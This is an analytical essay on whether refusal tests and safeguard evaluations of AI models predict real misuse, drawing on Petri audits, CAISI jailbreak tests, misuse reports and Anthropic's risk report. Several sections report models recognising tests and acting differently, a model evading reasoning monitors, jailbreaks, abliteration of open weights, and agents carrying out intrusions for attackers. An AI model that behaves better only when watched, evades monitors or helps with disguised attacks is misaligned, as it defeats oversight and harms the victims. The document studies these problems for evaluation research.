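Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a tool with 181 scenarios. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each investigate every scenario once, which gives 362 transcripts per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then score each transcript, so each tested model gets 1,086 scores on each behavior.

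In January 2026, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best overall results, and both rarely cooperated with misuse. Older models were much more likely to give replies that could help someone make drugs or plan a terrorist attack. In February, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was best or near best at avoiding cooperation with misuse and on the other safety measures. Anthropic published these scores as charts with 95% confidence intervals.

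Averaging three graders reduces the effect of any one grader's bias. If GPT-5.1 scored OpenAI's models too leniently, for example, two thirds of each average would still come from graders made by other companies. But some bias can remain against developers with no grader on the panel. Suppose that each grader gives its own company's models a misuse score 0.06 too low, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for Claude, GPT and Gemini models would all be 0.02 too low, so they could still be compared with one another. Grok models would get no such discount and would look 0.02 worse than they should. (The 0.06 is invented.)

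Averaging can't remove mistakes that the graders share. If all three treat a polite redirection as compliance, the error goes into the average at full size. With three graders whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

(1 + 2*ρ*)/3

times that of a single grader. When the errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), averaging cuts the variance by two thirds. At *ρ* = 0.8 it cuts it by only 13%. The 1,086 scores are also three readings of the same 362 transcripts, so they contain much less information than 1,086 separate conversations would.

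Some differences arise before the grading, so adding more graders wouldn't fix them. In the January comparison, Anthropic ran its own and OpenAI's models without extended reasoning by default, to bring out a wider range of behavior. Opus 4.6 complies with harmful requests more often when it reasons less, so this setting may make a model look worse than it is in a product where it normally reasons.

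A more serious problem is that Claude models recognized Petri as a test more often than other companies' models did, so evaluation awareness could explain part of Claude's lead. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a filter that made the auditor revise unrealistic messages. With both changes, Claude models mentioned being tested less often, with a median drop of 47%. Rates of misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models, which is some evidence that awareness wasn't responsible for the good scores. However, about half of the mentions remained, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

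Scores from different versions of Petri aren't directly comparable, as with Anthropic's main audit. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it replaced both auditors and all three graders with newer models, according to *Petri*, a page of notes on the tool. xAI's audit of Grok was also built on Petri 2.0 but used a different measure of misuse, so its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's.

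Anthropic has since released an add-on called Dish that can run Petri with a model's real system prompt and the software it is deployed with. This should make the tests harder for the model to recognize. It also means that a difference between two models' scores could come from their instructions instead of their training.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has reported the largest gap between developers in misuse susceptibility. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When a common jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

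Grader errors couldn't plausibly explain this gap. If, for every model, the grader flagged at least 80% of harmful replies and at most 20% of harmless ones, then by the formula above, R1-0528's true rate would be at least 92.5% and the US models' rate at most 10%. The gap would still be more than 80 points. By contrast, the small gap between Claude and o3 in OpenAI's test mostly disappeared when people read the replies.

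The result is still specific to one kind of attack, and a different jailbreak might have worked better on the US models. CAISI addressed this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and reported the result for whichever worked best on each model. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, and the comparison doesn't depend on a single jailbreak used on every model.

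However, picking the best of 30 attacks can exaggerate a model's weakness. Suppose each jailbreak had a 10% chance of working on any request, independently of the others. If a tester tried all 30 on the same 30 requests, the highest-scoring jailbreak would typically succeed on seven of them, or 23%, by chance. In a separate test of agent hijacking (CAISI's term for prompt injection against agents), CAISI avoided this problem by choosing the best attacks on one set of cases and measuring them on another.

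GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, even with the best jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might have received less useful help. CAISI therefore measured the amount of relevant detail as well as compliance. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the US models.

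GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on practical work, never refusing in ten CAISI tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. The tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and legitimate security researchers do similar work, so this isn't a 100% misuse rate. But it suggests that a criminal could get help from the model by not mentioning the motive.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where the only safeguard was the refusals trained into the model. It tested the US models as the public gets them, with their system-level safeguards on. The comparison is a fair test of which system an attacker could more easily misuse, since an attacker would face those safeguards on the US products, but it can't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

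The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with US models in July 2026. They switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure ability, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than how readily they comply. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

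The Kimi K3 assessment gives no compliance rate to compare with DeepSeek's 94%. Neither does CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which covered abilities and political censorship but not refusals.

An outside tester can at least avoid choosing tests that favor a particular result. For its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. The model did worse on some benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its own technical report. Those benchmarks measured ability, but committing to tests in advance would also be useful for measuring refusals.

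The exercises meet the conditions for comparison to different degrees:

| Exercise | Requests | How attempts count | Grader | Main obstacle to comparing developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's jailbreak test, 2025 | Same 60 questions in about 20 versions | Worst tenth of replies | Automated, with some manual review | More grader errors on Claude models |
| Anthropic's audit, 2025 | Conversations vary by model | Many simulated conversations | Mostly Claude models | Set-up may not suit OpenAI's reasoning models |
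| Petri 2.0 | Same 181 scenarios, but conversations vary | Average of two investigations each | Three models from different developers | Claude models recognize tests more often |
| CAISI's cyber requests, GLM-5.2 | Same 30 requests | Best of 30 jailbreaks for each model | AI models | System-level safeguards on US models only |

None of these exercises supports a precise ranking of models with similar scores. They are much more useful for identifying a model far weaker than the others, as R1-0528 was under CAISI's jailbreak.

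### Why refusals matter less when the weights are public

DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and some other models have open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own hardware. The download doesn't include the developer's filters or account monitoring. A user can also alter the weights to remove the trained refusals, which is called abliteration. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a "lower bound", because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

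A refusal rate still describes what happens to people who use the original model. Suppose 20% of would-be criminals use an altered copy that never refuses, and the original refuses 95% of harmful requests. The share of all their requests that get help is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%

If the developer raised the refusal rate to 99%, the share would fall only to about 21%, and even a perfect rate couldn't bring it below 20%. (These figures are invented.) The share using altered copies could also grow over time, because one skilled person can remove the refusals and post the result for others. Some people will still use the original, because removing refusals sometimes makes a model less capable and large models need expensive hardware.

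The problem also affects US developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the US models in CAISI's DeepSeek comparison, has open weights too, so its refusals under a jailbreak are weak evidence of what an altered copy would do.

For an open-weight model, the better safeguard is to make the model less able to help with misuse. A developer could, for example, leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Removing the model's refusals wouldn't replace the missing training. A score on a hacking test would then be more informative than a refusal rate, because it measures what the model can do.

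This protection has limits too. In an invented example, a model scores 40% on a hacking test, and its successor would score 80% if trained on the cyberattack material but scores 70% without it. Leaving the material out cancels only a quarter of the gain, so the successor is still much better at hacking than the older model. General programming skill also helps with hacking, and a developer couldn't remove it without making the model worse at ordinary work. A user with enough computing power could also train the downloaded model on hacking material and recover some of the lost ability.

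## Whether test figures predict misuse in live use

A refusal rate measures only one of the steps between a malicious request and any harm, even when the model runs only on its developer's servers and users therefore can't remove its refusals.

### The steps from a request to harm

The number of harmful outcomes to which a model contributes is the product of five quantities:

*N* × *c* × *s* × *h* × *a*

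- *N* is the number of malicious requests people make.
- *c* is the share with which the model complies.
- *s* is the share of those that get past every other safeguard.
- *h* is the share of the remaining answers that give the person help they couldn't easily have found elsewhere.
- *a* is the share of those people who can act on the help.

A refusal test estimates *c* only for requests like those on its list. Filter tests provide evidence about *s*. Exams for helpful-only models provide evidence about *h*, as do uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. No test can measure *N*, because *N* depends on what people outside the laboratory decide to do.

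The value of *s* is hard to estimate because many safeguards work slowly. Anthropic has described classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the conversation, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. These can stop a user's later requests, but they act only after the user has the answer to the first.

*N* can also change with the model. Suppose a new model complies with malicious requests at half the rate of the last one, but receives three times as many because it is more capable. It would then comply with 50% more malicious requests in total.

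Multiplying the average compliance rate by attackers' average ability to act on the answers can also badly underestimate the harm, because the people who get past a model's refusals may be the ones best able to use the answers. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled. They get answers to 5% of their requests and can act on half of those answers, while everyone else gets answers to 0.1% and can act on 1% of them. The averages are 0.59% and 5.9%, which multiply to about 3.5 usable answers per 10,000 requests. The true number is about 25, nearly all from the skilled group.

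### Ten thousand malicious requests to Claude Code

Opus 4.6 refused 83.20% of the malicious prompts in the Claude Code test on its own and 99.59% with the product's added instructions. If people sent 10,000 requests like those in the test, about 1,680 would succeed without the instructions and 41 with them.

The estimate of 41 per 10,000 is rough because it comes from two failures in 490 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5 to 147 per 10,000. The runs repeat only 49 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

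Suppose that other safeguards stop half of the successful requests, a tenth of the remaining answers add something new, and a quarter of the people who get those answers can act on them. The 1,680 successes then lead to 21 harmful outcomes, and the 41 lead to about 0.5. Different guesses would change both numbers, but the ratio between them would stay at 41 to 1 as long as the same guesses applied to both. A refusal test can therefore support a claim that a safeguard cut misuse by some factor, even when nobody knows how much misuse there is.

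However, the later steps may differ between the two. Requests that still succeed after a developer adds instructions are probably better disguised, and people who disguise requests well may be more capable in other ways.

Persistence changes the picture too. At a failure rate of 0.41%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9959^100 ≈ 34%

Independence is doubtful here, as in Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, because some prompts may be much more likely to get through than others. If both failures came from one prompt and the other 48 never succeed, someone who picked a request at random from the list and sent it 100 times would have about a 2% chance of getting help. If the failures came from two prompts, the chance would be about 4%. Two failures are too few to tell whether the chance is closer to these figures or to 34%.

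Real attackers also rarely resend the same words. They rewrite a refused request, which can raise their chances above those of a simple retry. On the other hand, each refused attempt gives the developer another opportunity to notice them. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt leads to a ban with probability *d*, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

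If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of succeeding (*p*) and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account caught (*d*), the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is at most 7.6%, however many times they try. So account monitoring can matter more than a further improvement in the refusal rate.

Bans work less well against people who use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who worked for a month using only stolen API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer). The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners'. An attacker with a stolen key can also connect the model to their own software, without Claude Code's instructions, so for that attacker the 16.8% failure rate may be a better guide than the 0.41%.

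### What developers find in live use

Anthropic's misuse report, published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It spans seven areas, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biology. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign.

The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. However, they also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

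The table sorts the work in five of these cases by whether a model could have recognized it as harmful from the task alone. The sorting is a judgment based on the developers' descriptions, and the wording of a request could change how the work is classified.

| Operation | Openly harmful work | Work that could look harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group (Anthropic) | Running commands on victims' systems, rebuilding malware that security products had detected | Registering domains, setting up servers |
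| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters (Anthropic) | Bulk theft of customer data and login tokens | Working out how a company's login software functions |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group (Anthropic) | Intrusions into companies' networks | Collecting public military documents, looking for flaws in lab copies of security products |
| French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic) | Attacks on at least four websites, theft of about 140,000 records | Reviewing code |
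| Russian influence operation (OpenAI) | Fake leaked documents | Internal reports |

All five operations combined both kinds of work. A refusal test made up of openly harmful requests covers only the middle column. If an operation needs 20 tasks and only two are openly harmful, a model that refused those two would score 100% on such a test and still do the other 18.

Agents make it easier to divide a job this way, even when no one plans to deceive the model. In the Chinese-speaking group's operation, a lead agent split the reconnaissance among many subagents working in parallel. A subagent that sees only its own piece has less reason to refuse than a model that sees the whole job. The Claude Code test and similar tests send the whole request to one model, so they may not capture this effect.

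The middle column casts more doubt on the refusal figures because it contains work that models are supposed to decline. Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it describes, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The model may not always have understood what it was doing, since an intrusion can resemble an authorized security test. A model that believes it is working for the system's owner may comply even if it would refuse someone it recognized as a criminal.

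One such failure can also do far more damage than a test result suggests, because a test would count it as just one compliant run. In a single operation by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

The influence cases, by contrast, show that the amount of harmful text a model agrees to write is a poor guide to an operation's success. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact, the first it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny. Yet ChatGPT mostly did the paperwork, and much of what the operation's front organization published was original research by people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators had AI write social media comments, which Antoniuk reports attracted little attention. They also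 placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

Refusals sometimes work in live use. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who wanted short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. The models declined to write personal attacks on him. The same users had also asked for public information about Li, a request that would look harmless on any test.

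By the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), such cases had already led OpenAI to look for patterns in what an actor does over time and give less weight to isolated exchanges. OpenAI found at the time that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests and gave hackers no new offensive capabilities. It still banned the accounts involved, because a user can misuse a model through requests that there is no reason to refuse.

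By September 2026, Anthropic's assessment of how much help attackers get was much less reassuring. It judges this help by speed, scale and depth, and concluded that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The difference between the two accounts may reflect better models, different attackers or different standards for what counts as new, none of which would show up in refusal rates.

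In biology, attackers make their requests look harmless. McPhillips reports for CNN that the same Anthropic publication includes five cases in which users got around regional blocks and hid the purpose of their research. The work involved possible attempts to make infectious diseases more dangerous, as well as new venoms and toxins. LatchBio's disguised biology requests to Grok 4.6 resemble this behavior more than a list of plain questions about weapons would.

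### Why detected cases do not give a rate

Dividing the number of published cases by the number of users doesn't give a misuse rate that can be compared with the result of a refusal test. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so even the mix of cases is little evidence of what ordinary misuse looks like.

Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. This collection is larger and less selective, but it has a similar problem, because the total number of violating accounts can't be calculated from the number of bans alone. The total would be 1,040 if Anthropic caught 80% of such accounts, and 8,320 if it caught 10%.

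Trends in bans are just as ambiguous. Suppose the true number of malicious accounts falls from 2,000 to 1,500 while the share the developer detects rises from 40% to 60%. Bans would rise from 800 to 900, and a reader might conclude that misuse was getting worse. This scenario is plausible, because Anthropic used its analysis of the 832 accounts to improve detection.

There is a way to estimate what detection misses if a developer has two independent ways to find misuse. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and through human investigations. Let *A* be the number that the automated safeguards found, *B* the number that investigators found and *M* the number that both found. The estimated total is

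*AB* / *M*

The split isn't public, but suppose the safeguards found 500 accounts and the investigators found 400, with 68 found by both. That makes 832 different accounts and an estimated total of about 2,940, so Anthropic would have caught roughly 28%. Investigators often start from automated alerts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Both methods may also miss the same careful attackers.

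The figure for the biology cases is closer to a rate. McPhillips reports that Anthropic identified about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days. A later count over the same length of time, using the same methods, could be compared with this one. But "potentially concerning" can include legitimate research, and the count doesn't show how many requests the model refused. The count is mostly evidence about *N*, the number of people who try, while a refusal test is evidence about *c*.

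Even a perfect count of malicious accounts would not give a developer the model's compliance rate, because one account might send a single request that the model refuses, while another might run agents for weeks. To compare live use with a test, the developer would need to know how many malicious requests the model received, including the ones it refused, and how it responded to each.

### Models that recognize a test

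The comparison also fails if a model behaves better in tests than in live use. Anthropic checked for this in Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in a test and rerunning the automated audit. The model then cooperated with misuse modestly more often.

The usual technique for this is called steering. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and researchers look for a direction *v* in those numbers that corresponds to a concept such as "this is a test". While the model works, they replace its internal state *x* with

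*x* − *αv*

where *α* sets the strength of the change. If the direction is right, the model should act as if the thought had not occurred to it.

The increase suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ordinary audit slightly understates how often Opus 4.6 would help a real criminal. Steering can disturb other things the model represents, so some of the extra cooperation could come from a general loss of judgment. Steering can also leave the model partly aware that it is being tested, in which case the true effect would be larger. Anthropic repeated the experiment on tests of deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology, and separately estimated how often the model recognized a test without mentioning it.

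A simple calculation puts a limit on how far awareness can distort a score. Let *w* be the share of test conversations in which awareness affects the model's choices. In the most misleading case, the model never cooperates with misuse in those conversations. If its measured cooperation rate is *m*, its rate in the remaining conversations is

*m* / (1 − *w*)

In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. Without that awareness, the rate of cooperation with misuse could be at most 1.75 times the measured rate, provided that the transcripts it shaped were otherwise as likely as the rest to show cooperation. If awareness shaped a choice in 90% of transcripts, the rate could be ten times the measured one. Awareness at today's levels could therefore hide a moderate weakness, but it would have to become much more common to make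 a dangerous model appear safe. These limits would be higher if the model mostly recognized the scenarios where it would otherwise have failed.

OpenAI reported stronger signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, and found it better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The signs alone don't show how much the model's refusals depend on awareness, but a suppression experiment like the one on Opus 4.6 could help measure this.

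A model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on good safety results than on bad ones. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused a dangerous biology task. Awareness is very unlikely to explain that result, since a model trying to look safe would have refused, but it could have inflated the updated version's perfect score.

### How Anthropic judges the risk of biological and chemical misuse

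In a Risk Report published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic tried to use evidence about its models to judge what harm they might cause. According to an article on Webull, the company rated the risk as low for both known and novel types of chemical and biological weapons, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

The two ratings are based on different ideas about who would benefit from AI. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic expects AI to make little difference to a well-resourced group that wants a known weapon, because such a group could already make one. The concern with known weapons is therefore people with fewer resources. AI could help even well-resourced groups make novel weapons. In both cases, the main worry is a disease that could cause a pandemic.

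Anthropic first assesses what the models can do by considering how much they help with realistic biology tasks, how people perform with and without them, and what experts think of the results. It argues that the models' poor strategic judgment makes a single exchange unlikely to help much, and that sustained use is more dangerous. This evidence concerns *h*, the value of the help, and *a*, the person's ability to use it.

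In thezvi's account, the evidence on safeguards is mainly about blocking classifiers, not how often the model itself refuses. Anthropic concentrates on "universal" jailbreaks, single methods that get answers to nearly any forbidden question, because a harmful project may require many answers. If building a weapon required answers to ten separate questions, a jailbreak that worked on each 30% of the time would get all ten about 0.0006% of the time, while a universal one that worked on each 95% of the time would get all ten about 60% of the time.

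thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two points. For someone who needs a single answer, the weaker jailbreak has a 30% chance of supplying it, and the distinction between universal and ordinary jailbreaks loses most of its importance. The objection is strongest for people who already have training and a laboratory. A novice would probably need many answers, so Anthropic's focus makes more sense for them.

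For novel weapons, Anthropic also puts numbers on the chain of events. It estimates a 1–10% chance that any given threat actor makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases it. It treats an overall risk of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Those are exactly the figures that the three ranges give for ten threat actors:

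10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 50

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 20,000

This calculation doesn't include a refusal rate, but safeguards could affect it through the chance of success. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success without AI and 10% with a model's full help. If safeguards stop 90% of attempts to get that help, the chance is 5.5%, so AI raises the risk by a tenth instead of doubling it. An error in the estimated number of actors, or in their willingness to try, could easily outweigh that difference. thezvi thinks Anthropic's figures for both attempts and eventual use are too low.

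The report also shows why a safeguard's test score may not reflect how well it protects in practice. Anthropic first deployed models with the blocking classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on some of its contractors' traffic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. According to thezvi, the traffic was labeled for internal use and came from roughly 50,000 people giving feedback on the models' answers.

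A test of the classifiers would not have revealed this, because the classifiers themselves were working. If they miss a share *m* of dangerous requests, and a share *g* of those requests arrives by a route where they don't run, the share that gets past them is

*g* + (1 − *g*)*m*

If *m* and *g* are both 1%, the failure rate is 1.99%. A gap covering one request in a hundred would therefore nearly double the failure rate without changing any test score.

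Anthropic found no evidence that the contractors had misused the models, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. In thezvi's reading, the UK's AI Security Institute found new jailbreaks more effectively than Anthropic's other sources did. That is reassuring about the institute's work, but it suggests that Anthropic would have missed a good deal by searching alone.

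Anthropic judged the overall biological risk to be low but not negligible, which thezvi considers reasonable for now. That judgment relies heavily on how hard biological weapons are to make and how few people would try. It would have to rely more on refusals and filters if models became better at supplying the expertise that would-be attackers lack.

### No published study links test scores to observed misuse

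Nobody appears to have published a study comparing models' refusal rates or attack success rates with how often people actually misused those models. Such a study would be the most direct way to find out whether the tests predict real-world misuse.

OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest to showing that test figures predict misuse in live use. Its estimates of how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content typically differed from the rates in real traffic by a factor of 1.2. This is good evidence that a test built from a random sample of conversations can predict what a model will write in similar conversations. But disallowed content includes, for example, sexual material that harms nobody else, and the comparison didn't track anyone who set out to commit a crime.

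Anthropic also studied how Opus 4.6 behaved in an external pilot before release, using data from participants who had agreed to share it. This avoids the bias of looking only at detected cases. But it is better suited to finding harm that the model starts itself than misuse by users, because such participants are unlikely to include many criminals.

A rougher comparison is possible using Anthropic's September report. The company found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. All the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Effective safeguards could explain this, but so could limited use, since Fable 5 came out on June 9 and was available for less than a third of the period. If Fable had 5% of the relevant use and there were 20 independent cases, there would be a 36% chance that none involved it, even if its safeguards made no difference. Attackers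 may also have avoided Fable because of its safeguards, which would protect Fable without reducing the total number of attacks.

A proper study would need a very large random sample of conversations with each model, and only the developers have those conversations. Suppose one model helps with serious misuse in one conversation per 100,000, and another does so half as often. In a million conversations with each, reviewers would expect to find about ten cases and five, but a difference that large arises by chance about 30% of the time when two models are equally safe. In ten million conversations with each, they would expect about 100 cases and 50, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Automated graders could read that many conversations, but people would need to check what they flagged, because false alarms would greatly outnumber real cases.

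The sample would not solve the problem that different models attract different users. A developer could avoid this problem by first introducing a new safeguard for a random half of accounts. Both halves would then contain about the same share of malicious users, and the developer could compare how often the model helped them. If a test had predicted a 41-fold reduction, as the Claude Code figures do for Opus 4.6, the developer could check whether a similar reduction occurred in live use.
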